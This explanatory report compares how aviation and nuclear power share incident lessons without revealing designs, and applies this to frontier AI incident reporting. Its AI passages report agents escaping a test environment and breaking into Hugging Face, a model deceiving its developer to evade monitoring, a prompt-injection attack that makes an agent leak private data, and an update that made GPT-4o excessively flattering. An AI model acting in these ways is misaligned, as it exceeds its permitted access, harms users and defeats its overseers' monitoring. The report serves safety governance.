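# Sharing lessons from failures without sharing the technology: aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and frontier AI

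## What is a failure lesson, and how does it differ from the technology?

A failure lesson is knowledge of what went wrong with a technology, under what conditions, why the defences did not stop it, and what would prevent a repeat. It is separate from the technology itself, which consists of the designs, code, data and know-how needed to build or run the system that failed. Airlines, nuclear operators and computer security teams have exchanged failure lessons for decades, often with competitors, while keeping their designs to themselves.

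In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that act with little human supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported break-ins by their own systems. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He argued that lessons from incidents should be shared across companies and countries, and cited aviation as the model.

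All four companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the state's legal definition of a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that a broad definition covers fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses risky models.

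### Incidents, near misses and precursors

An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a limit the operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as when a reactor exceeds its temperature limit but cools down without hurting anyone.

Sources differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident or accident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harmful events and near misses as incidents. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* includes events with only potential consequences in its definition of "accident", provided those consequences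 matter for safety. An event could therefore be an accident under the agency's safety standards but only an incident on the international scale for rating nuclear events.

The definition matters because it determines which events people record. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act requires harm that has already happened. California's equivalent also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

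Near misses matter mainly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The IAEA adds that as plants become safer, serious events become too rare to support firm conclusions, but trends in minor events can still show which barriers are weak. This argument assumes that near misses and accidents have the same underlying causes. The World Health Organization (WHO) concedes in *Adverse event reporting*, its 2005 draft guidelines for hospitals, that nobody has proved this.

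A precursor is an earlier, milder event that has the main elements of a later accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) treats a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, a chain of events that would have become an accident if one more event had occurred. For example, a valve that moves sluggishly one winter is a precursor, and the same valve sticking the next winter while an operator happens to be watching is a near miss.

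The root cause of a failure is the underlying condition that must change to prevent the failure from recurring, and a corrective action is a change that removes that condition or strengthens a defence. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) describes how investigators find root causes by reconstructing the sequence of events and asking "why?" until they reach the underlying condition. A stuck valve, for example, is seldom the root cause, because a replacement will also stick if the conditions stay the same.

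### Five layers of an incident report

A complete incident report contains five layers of information:

1. what happened
2. the conditions that allowed it
3. why the defences failed
4. the fix
5. the design detail of the system

Layer 3 exists because operators of hazardous systems rarely rely on a single safeguard. Nuclear engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several barriers, so that if one fails the others can still prevent harm. Explaining a serious event therefore usually requires explaining why each of several barriers failed.

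An invented example shows how a failure lesson can be separated from the technology. Two competing chemical plants, Ashby and Brook, make the same solvent, each by a secret process. As Ashby restarts after a six-week shutdown, the valve that feeds cooling water to the reactor sticks less than half open. The reactor goes 20 degrees over its temperature limit before an operator opens a bypass by hand. Nobody is hurt. Ashby's engineers take the valve apart and find mineral scale on the stem, left by hard water that had stood in the pipe. The control-room screen had shown the valve as fully open because it displayed the computer's command, not the valve's actual position. An alarm sounded, but it had gone off falsely at most restarts, and the crew were in the habit of silencing it.

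| Layer | At Ashby (invented) | Does Brook need it to prevent a repeat? | Would it help Brook copy the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What happened | Cooling valve stuck at restart; reactor went 20 degrees over its limit | Yes, in outline | Hardly |
| 2. Conditions | Hard water stood in the pipe for six weeks; no rule required a valve test before restart | Yes | No |
| 3. Failed defences | Screen showed the command, not the position; crew silenced an alarm they had stopped trusting | Yes | No |
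| 4. Fix | Drain the pipe at shutdown, test the valve before restart, fit a position sensor, repair the alarm | Yes | Very little |
| 5. Design detail | Catalyst recipe, reactor drawings, temperature profile, control code | No | Yes |

With the first four layers, Brook can inspect its own valves the same afternoon without learning anything about Ashby's catalyst. But a lesson can still reveal some of the technology. If Ashby wrote that the reactor reached 190 degrees against a limit of 170, Brook would learn roughly how hot Ashby runs its process, which Ashby may want to hide. Ashby can give the same lesson by saying only that the reactor went 20 degrees over its limit. Separating the lesson from the technology is harder if the scale came from a secret additive in Ashby's water, because explaining layer 2 would then reveal part of layer 5. Ashby may also regard the failure itself as property,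 since trade secret law can protect knowledge of what does not work.

AI incidents can be divided into similar layers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an agent that sends a user's private data to a third party after reading a web page that contains malicious instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The leak belongs to layer 1, the agent's access to the malicious page to layer 2, poor input filtering to layer 3, and better filtering or a block on known bad sites to layer 4. A competitor could act on the information in these four layers. Layer 5 would contain the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data, and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).

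Establishing the cause of a failure requires more information. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. Some of this is sensitive, such as the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Public incident databases usually lack such sensitive information because they depend on voluntary reports. One of their examples shows how closely a cause can be tied to a system's design. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. The broad lesson, that developers should test such changes together, reveals almost nothing about the technology, but a rival who wanted to know which combination to avoid would need to know how OpenAI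 trains its models.

Existing templates for AI incident reports differ widely in how much detail they collect on layer 5. Sidhu and colleagues compared three of them. The European Commission's template has fields for the product and version that failed, and two open questions about what went wrong and why. A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls for technical documentation about the model and its data. The OECD's gives more weight to how people were using the system and how autonomous it was. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the variation to a lack of agreement on what a report is for, because some reports need only flag an event for investigation, while others should let a reader work out the cause.

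### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "incident reporting" loosely to cover several activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, separates three. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share some safety information.

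| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
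| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

At Ashby, the operator who opens the bypass is responding to the incident. A letter to the safety inspectorate would be a report, and a telephone call to Brook would be sharing. The letter might never reach Brook, so an industry can have strict reporting and still learn little from it.

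The Forum would leave most near misses and precursors to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad reporting duties bury useful signals, and that companies will share less voluntarily if what they say can trigger a legal duty to report. This argument has some merit, but the Forum's members are also the companies that such duties would bind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues instead that voluntary schemes are unlikely to uncover near misses that could hurt a developer's reputation, so governments will have to mandate some disclosure.

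### Learning and accountability

Part of that disagreement is about purpose. A reporting system can serve learning, which aims to prevent future failures, or accountability, which holds people responsible for past ones. According to WHO's 2005 guidelines, the rest of the system's design depends on this choice. Learning systems are usually voluntary, cover a wide range of events and work best when reports are confidential. Accountability systems are usually mandatory, cover a short list of serious events and carry penalties. Hospitals often see accountability systems as "all risk and no gain", and these systems typically receive relatively few reports.

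WHO considers it possible for one system to serve both aims. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, found this rare in practice because the two aims call for conflicting designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer the evidence for it. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that responded to federal investigations with denials and misleading language, including one that later recalled vehicles for the fault in dispute.

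Accountability still has benefits. Wei and Heim also cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to a state's attorney general cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. The laws may have deterred careless practice. One solution is to run two reporting channels, one mandatory and one voluntary. When WHO wrote its guidelines, Dutch hospitals had to tell the inspectorate about adverse events that led to death or permanent impairment, and reported the rest voluntarily. A report in either channel improves safety only after someone investigates, finds the weakness and shares the lesson with others who have the same weakness.

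### Why firms keep quiet

Even a firm with nothing to fear from a regulator has a reason to stay silent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten plants run similar cooling valves. Disclosing a failure costs Ashby $3 million in lost customers, legal fees and staff time, and saves each of the other nine plants an expected $1 million. The industry gains $6 million overall, but Ashby loses $3 million. If every plant has one such failure and all ten disclose, each loses $3 million and saves $9 million, for a net gain of $6 million. But a plant that learns from the others and hides its own failure saves the full $9 million and loses nothing.

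Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out a version of this problem for two firms that protect their computers. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. If it shares what it learns, a fraction of its spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest case firm 1 ends up spending

x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

where x₁* and x₂* are the amounts the firms would spend without any sharing, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the fractions that firm 1 and firm 2 share. Say both would spend 100 alone, and both share half. Each then spends about 67 and has the protection that used to cost 100. Now firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 carries on. Firm 2 must go back to spending 100, half of which still protects firm 1, so firm 1 can cut its own spending to 50. Silence has saved firm 1 about 17 and cost its partner 33. Gordon and colleagues conclude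 that, when firms may choose how much to share, they end up sharing nothing, and in this example both are back at 100.

In the model, disclosure doesn't damage a firm's reputation and neither firm profits from a breach at the other, but free-riding alone is enough to stop them from sharing. Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, minus the losses expected if everybody shared fully. This would align each firm's interest with the group's. However, the body would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects that member's risk, which would require a lot of disclosure from firms that are already reluctant to share.

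Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, include the embarrassment that sharing can cause, through leaks, bad publicity and lost sales, and still reach a more hopeful result. In their model, better security also raises customers' demand for the products, so sharing is worth more when products are close substitutes and competition is fierce. Openness by one firm also encourages openness by the other. Rivalry therefore need not rule out sharing, provided that customers reward security. However, *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass these reports to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

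A safe harbour is a legal promise to limit or rule out using an honest report to punish whoever made it. Participants in a workshop on AI risk, reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), favoured that kind of protection. It would reduce the risk from courts and regulators, but not the risk from rivals, which depends on what the report contains. The participants also suggested that, in risk models, the structure of a risk is often more useful to others than the exact parameters, which are more sensitive and harder to apply in a different setting. If the same holds for incidents, the most secret part of an incident report may be the part that outsiders need least. Evidence from working systems can help to show how much of layers 1 to 4 a company or a state can share while keeping layer 5 to itself.

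## How do competing airlines learn from each other's incidents?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia while descending through cloud towards Dulles International Airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline investigated and warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

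The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the crash to a misunderstanding over the phrase "cleared for the approach". According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a controller gave Flight 514 this clearance when it was still 44 nautical miles from the airport. The captain believed controllers would not issue it until the descent path was clear of obstacles, so the crew began descending to 1,800 feet at once. The controller believed the pilots were responsible for staying above the terrain. The approach chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet before a point called Round Hill, but only in its overhead view. The side view, which the crew seem to have relied on, showed only the 1,800 feet that applied nearer the runway. During the descent, the captain noticed the higher figure,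 discussed it with the others and decided it did not apply.

The airline that had the earlier escape was United, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*; the NTSB did not name it. In January 1974 United had started a programme that let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. In October a crew used it to report that they had gone down to 1,800 feet too early at Dulles, which they realised only when they reviewed the chart after landing. United contacted the Dulles tower and afterwards believed that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It then told its crews in a notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, and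 that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

That notice described the conditions behind the failure and a fix (layers 2 and 4 of an incident report). Nothing in it would have helped a competitor win passengers, so commercial secrecy was not the reason it stayed inside United. The NTSB found that the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report such hazards, and witnesses testified that people kept quiet for fear of punishment.

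A shared warning might have saved Flight 514, but this is less certain than later accounts suggest. TWA itself and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase, and the FAA had not resolved the problem. Yet about half an hour before the crash, another crew received a similar clearance far from the airport, asked the controller for the minimum safe altitude and landed without trouble. A reminder to ask for that altitude might have been enough to prevent the crash.

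### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975, and that August NASA agreed to receive and analyse the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

The FAA writes the rules of flying, fines people who break them and suspends their licences, so it had good reason to have NASA run the reporting system. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the new system. NASA is a trusted intermediary, a body that receives reports and spreads lessons but cannot punish those who report and does not compete with them.

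NASA is not fully independent of the FAA, which funds the system, so reporters are protected by rules about what information the two agencies can share. In its current advisory circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA agrees not to ask NASA for any report or for anything that might reveal who was involved, and NASA agrees not to hand it over. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

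### One report, from filing to newsletter

Suppose a controller tells an airline pilot to fly a holding pattern, the oval that aircraft trace while they wait, but the cockpit chart shows it turning the opposite way from what the controller expects. The pilot can report this by filling in a form on the ASRS website or mailing a paper one. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms. The reporter's name and contact details go on an identification strip at the top.

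Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to the NASA briefing. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually judge from a short account whether a chart error is a nuisance or a danger. They also look for reports of accidents and crimes, which the system does not protect. NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Department of Justice and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. It therefore tells people not to send such reports to ASRS.

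If the hazard requires action, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office. It sends an alert bulletin for urgent cases and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. In 2023, for example, NASA sent a notice about the holding pattern at a radio beacon called Gipper. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' and controllers' charts disagreed and said it should have them corrected by 5 October. The pilot and controller understood the same procedure differently, as in the case of Flight 514, but this time someone outside the cockpit found out early.

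An analyst may also telephone the reporter to clarify a point, so the form asks for a name. ASRS is therefore confidential rather than anonymous, and its staff briefly know who the reporter is. They then de-identify the report by deleting anything that might identify the reporter or other people in it, though an alert about a faulty chart still has to name the chart. NASA stamps the identification strip, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff destroy the original report when the work is finished.

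The analysts combine several reports of the same event into one record. They sort every report into broad categories, but code only some in detail and enter them into the public database. Anyone can search these records, including a competing airline's safety department, and users have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006. CALLBACK, a free monthly newsletter, also publishes excerpts from some reports, so pilots can read about other people's mistakes. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), the June issue, was about how surprise slows a crew's decisions.

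By April 2026 ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The system received about 400 reports a month in its first years. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000, although NASA's table for February 2026 shows 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each.

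Because people choose what to report, these numbers measure willingness to report and are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. NASA also cannot order anyone to act on them. Its *Program Outputs* describes a system that has no operational authority of its own and depends on the cooperation of others. The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 showed how much can depend on whether anyone acts on the warnings in safety data. Many other fields have still copied the design, including American railways and firefighting, and the SAFE proposal for AI incidents also follows it.

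### What the immunity covers

What pilots often call ASRS "immunity" consists of two separate protections in an FAA circular that the FAA lists as active. One bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, makes this binding for violations of the general flying rules.

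The other protection applies when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example because a controller saw the aircraft leave its altitude. The FAA can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
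3. No FAA enforcement action has found the person guilty of a violation in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip removes the reporter's name from NASA's files and gives the reporter the proof to show the FAA under the fourth condition. Under the third condition, a pilot who benefits from the waiver once would, on a plain reading, be ineligible for the next five years, because the FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty.

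The waiver also excludes air traffic controllers covered by a separate programme, and it binds only the FAA, so it does not protect people from their employers or from lawsuits. The FAA notes that the circular does not have the force of law. Even so, the waiver gives people a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise keep quiet about. The FAA justifies it by treating a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent future violations.

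### Staff reports and flight recorders

ASRS collects individual reports from anyone in aviation. Airlines also run their own programmes, two of which supply most of the data that competing airlines later pool.

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report safety problems, including their own violations, to the airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary action. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and decides what to do next. This involves the regulator directly, which ASRS was built to avoid, but it also lets the people who can change a procedure or retrain a crew work on the case themselves. More than 500 organisations have signed ASAP agreements with the FAA, according to Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots. ASAP does not give blanket immunity either, as the aviation lawyer Tyler Conklin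 points out. An FAA order, *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003), shields the reports from public disclosure so that outsiders cannot obtain them through the regulator.

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses recorded flight data instead of testimony. The airline routinely downloads the data from its aircraft and searches it for signs of trouble, such as an approach flown too fast or too steeply. The data can reveal events that no one noticed or wished to admit, but it cannot explain why a crew was late in slowing down, which a staff report may do. Under a separate rule, 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA may not use data from an approved FOQA programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

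Both programmes can make an airline safer on their own. But United's 1974 programme, which resembled an early ASAP, shows the weakness of relying on such a programme alone. A single airline sees only its own share of the events at an airport, and may reasonably decide that a misread chart was just one crew's mistake.

### How rivals pool their data

Since 2007, US airlines have combined these records in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA funds. By 2013 it held data from 44 airlines, including more than 136,000 ASAP reports and recorder data from over 9 million flights, according to an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). McCollum reports in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that after 15 years ASIAS had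 46 airlines, which together flew over 99% of US airline operations.

The airlines send this data to MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, rather than to each other or to the FAA. They first remove the names of the crew and the airline. MITRE signs an agreement with each participant that sets out how it will store, use and pass on the data. It combines flight data and staff reports with public records such as weather and air traffic. Airlines classify events differently, so MITRE has to translate their reports into a common vocabulary before it can count events.

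According to the ASIAS portal, a board with members from government and industry decides which questions the analysts may study. Airlines receive the results and can compare themselves with industry benchmarks. For example, if an airline flies too many unstable approaches into a particular airport, it can see whether other airlines have the same problem there. If they do, the cause probably lies in the airport's procedures; otherwise, the airline should look at its own training.

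The 2013 audit and ASIAS's published principles show how access is divided:

| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| MITRE | The stored data, without the names of crews or airlines |
| An airline that contributes | Its own data, study results and industry benchmarks |
| A rival airline | The same results and benchmarks, but never another member's data directly |
| FAA headquarters staff | Confidential portions, through about 70 accounts in 2013 |
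| FAA field inspectors | In 2013, generally only public data, unless an airline chose to show more or they joined an approved study |
| Accident investigators (NTSB) | Answers to written requests about significant accidents |

The last row comes from a 2012 agreement between the FAA and the NTSB. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the NTSB may not publish what it receives without the board's consent, and no party may use the pooled data to measure the safety of an individual contributor. The data therefore can't be used to rank airlines by how often their pilots make mistakes, although it is the most complete in the country for that purpose.

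The ASIAS principles also prohibit punitive use of the data and restrict it to finding, monitoring and reducing safety problems that affect the whole system. This restriction implicitly rules out competitive use, but the published principles contain no separate clause against it. The safeguards are instead that each airline keeps the rights to its data and that MITRE has no commercial interest in it. CANSO, the international association of air traffic control providers, is more explicit. Its *Safety Data Governance* (2024) forbids members to use shared safety data for commercial, competitive or punitive purposes, in litigation or to check compliance with rules.

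One early ASIAS study shows the benefit of pooling. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* recounts that, after the loss of that flight, the agency ordered airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Decades later, pilots were reporting more false or overcautious terrain warnings in northern California. Crews who hear such warnings too often may stop believing them, as the operators at Ashby did. The analysts used the study's findings to locate other parts of the country with frequent alerts, and the FAA developed measures to reduce the alerts. More recently, ASIAS published a study of the hazards of circle-to-land approaches, in which a pilot approaches one runway on instruments and then circles by sight to land on another. PRISM shared the study in *SafetyWire* (2026), its newsletter for aviation safety managers.

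The secrecy keeps potentially useful information from FAA inspectors. In a survey by the DOT Office of Inspector General, 74% of the FAA inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought access to its national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. For instance, an inspector who learned that an aircraft type was causing trouble elsewhere could check the same type locally. The FAA said airlines had never supplied the data for use in surveillance. It promised to give inspectors trend information by 2010, then moved the date to 2015, but inspectors still did not have the national trends in 2021.

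At first, few formal safety measures came from confidential data. Between 2007 and 2013, the joint government and industry team that uses ASIAS findings identified 76 safety measures, five of which came from confidential ASIAS data. The audit counts only formal measures, so it misses whatever airlines changed after seeing their own benchmarks or talking to each other at InfoShare, a closed meeting held twice a year for more than 500 safety staff. Determining whether any of this reduces accidents requires evidence from outside the programmes.

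The structure partly eases the free-riding problem that Gordon and colleagues described. ASIAS shares its detailed results with participants, so an airline that withholds its data loses access to them. But members still decide which programmes to run and how much data to send, and a member with few reports to offer sees the same benchmarks as one with many.

### Investigations and the duty to report

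The channels described so far depend on people volunteering information, but states have a duty to investigate accidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the rules for these investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and any court case should be separate from the investigation.

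The state where the accident happened leads the inquiry. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the state that oversees its operator, may each send a representative, along with technical advisers who often come from the airline or the manufacturer. Experts from countries that compete in aircraft manufacturing therefore regularly take part in the same investigation. The lead state should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a public final report within a year. Its recommendations go to whoever can act on them, including authorities in other states. After the Flight 514 accident, the NTSB made 14 recommendations to the FAA, which later required altitude limits in approach clearances of this kind.

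Investigators name the airline and publish far more detail than ASRS does, so they need other ways to protect candour. Annex 13 restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. According to a collection of national practices published by ICAO, US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings to the public. It also bars the release of safety information volunteered outside an accident investigation if the NTSB finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering such information. Another US statute bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

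The European Union goes further by making reporting compulsory for many events that harmed nobody. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff to report listed types of event within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to notify the national aviation authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results and planned actions within 30 days, and final results in principle within three months. The authorities copy the reports into a European Central Repository that regulators and accident investigators throughout the Union can search. The regulation also requires a voluntary channel for other events, which makes the system much like the two-track one that Dutch hospitals had.

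ASRS protects reporters by keeping their identities from the regulator. In the European system, the employer generally knows who made a report, but the law forbids it to penalise staff for what they report. States may not normally prosecute unintentional breaches that they discover only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Aviation professionals call this approach "just culture". It produces fuller reports than a purely voluntary system can count on and gives the authority a company's own analysis, but staff have to trust that a manager who knows their name will obey the law.

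A competing airline, however, has no general right to browse the repository. It can request information as an interested party and may use what it receives only for the purpose stated in the request. Otherwise it learns from what regulators choose to publish.

### Which layers each channel carries

| Channel | 1. What happened | 2. Conditions | 3. Failed defences | 4. Fix | 5. Design detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
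| ASRS | As the reporter saw it | Often | Sometimes | Usually left to whoever receives the alert | Almost none |
| ASAP (inside one airline) | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Internal procedures |
| FOQA (inside one airline) | Precisely, from recorders | Partly | Partly | No | Raw operating data |
| ASIAS (among airlines) | As patterns across many flights | Yes | Often | Proposed by joint safety teams | Withheld from other members |
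| Annex 13 investigation | In full | In full | In full | Recommendations | As much as the cause requires |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Yes | Yes, after analysis | Often | The company's planned actions | Sometimes, to the authority |

A pilot can easily report that nobody caught an error but may not know that a controller's display could have shown it. Finding that out often takes an investigator. The NTSB, which had access to information from both the flight and air traffic control, found that the radar system at Dulles already received Flight 514's altitude but that the FAA did not use it to warn controllers of a dangerous descent. The FAA later modified the system to give that warning.

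The ASRS column is nearly empty partly because of how airlines compete. They compete on fares, routes and service, but they buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and fly them into the same airports under the same controllers. Most of what one airline learns from a misread chart or a confusing clearance is useful to all the others and reveals nothing that gives it a commercial advantage. Raw recorder data is more sensitive because it could show a rival how an airline runs its flights, so it stays with MITRE. If the fault lies in the aircraft, the design details belong to the manufacturer, and investigators must decide how much the public needs to see, as they did after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

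## How do nuclear operators share lessons despite secrecy?

Power companies, like airlines, buy their equipment from a few manufacturers, so a fault in one reactor often exists in several others. In the 1970s, American companies had no reliable way to tell each other about such faults. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began in almost the same way as an event eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox.

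### The same valve, eighteen months apart

Both plants had pressurised water reactors, which pump water past the hot fuel under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens, and should close once the pressure falls. If the valve sticks open, cooling water keeps escaping, and the rest can boil away and leave the fuel uncovered.

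*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* is a first-hand account of the Davis-Besse event of 24 September 1977 by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty. The steam generator lost its water supply and stopped drawing heat from the reactor. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened and stayed open after the pressure had fallen.

The pressuriser gauge then showed the water level rising although the reactor was losing water, because steam forming elsewhere in the system had pushed water up into the pressuriser. Operators had learned to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because that would leave no cushion of steam to absorb pressure changes. Misled by the gauge, the crew interfered with the emergency pumps, which had started automatically to replace the lost water. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve in line with the stuck one,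 which stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

Several people saw that the event could have been much worse. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the fuel. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer there warned that operators needed more precise instructions. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had raised the same danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, independently analysed the misleading gauge and sent the result to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed any of this on to the plants. Before the accident, relief valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants,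 and the company had not told its customers.

The owner of Three Mile Island had also had a warning from its own reactor, where the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. The owner responded by fitting an indicator light in the control room, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The invented Ashby plant had the same fault.

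On the morning of the accident the valve stuck open again. The light showed that a signal had been sent to close it, and the crew believed it had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for over two hours. The metal tubes enclosing about 90% of the fuel rods failed, though very little radioactive iodine escaped from the plant. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not interfered with the pumps.

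A useful notice could have been one sentence long: if the pressuriser level rises while the pressure falls, suspect an open relief valve and keep the emergency pumps running. It would have revealed nothing about how Babcock & Wilcox designed its reactors. The commission described the failure to pass on the warning as a breakdown in communication within and between the companies, and did not find that anyone had withheld it to protect a trade secret.

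It is less certain that the notice would have reached the operators. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, and months more could pass before anyone there read them. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The commission therefore wanted the industry to collect and analyse information on events at all plants, share the results internationally, set deadlines for any resulting changes, and enforce its own standards.

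### INPO: notices that plants have to act on

In 1979 the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do much of the work of sharing lessons. INPO is a private body without legal powers. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consists of utility executives, and most members of a separate advisory council come from outside the industry. INPO is a trusted intermediary in the sense that it neither sells electricity nor fines anyone, although the companies it judges also govern it.

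The industry calls the lessons it draws from events at working plants "operating experience". Plants report their events to INPO, whose analysts look for those that could happen elsewhere or that form a pattern across several sites. INPO then issues an event report at one of four levels. According to the part on INPO's work in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026), Level 1 and 2 reports belong to the highest tier of INPO documents, which its chief executive releases. Level 3 reports provide supporting guidance, and plants may use Level 4 reports at their discretion. Grading helps plants tell important warnings from trivial ones, which was difficult in both the control room and the training department at Three Mile Island.

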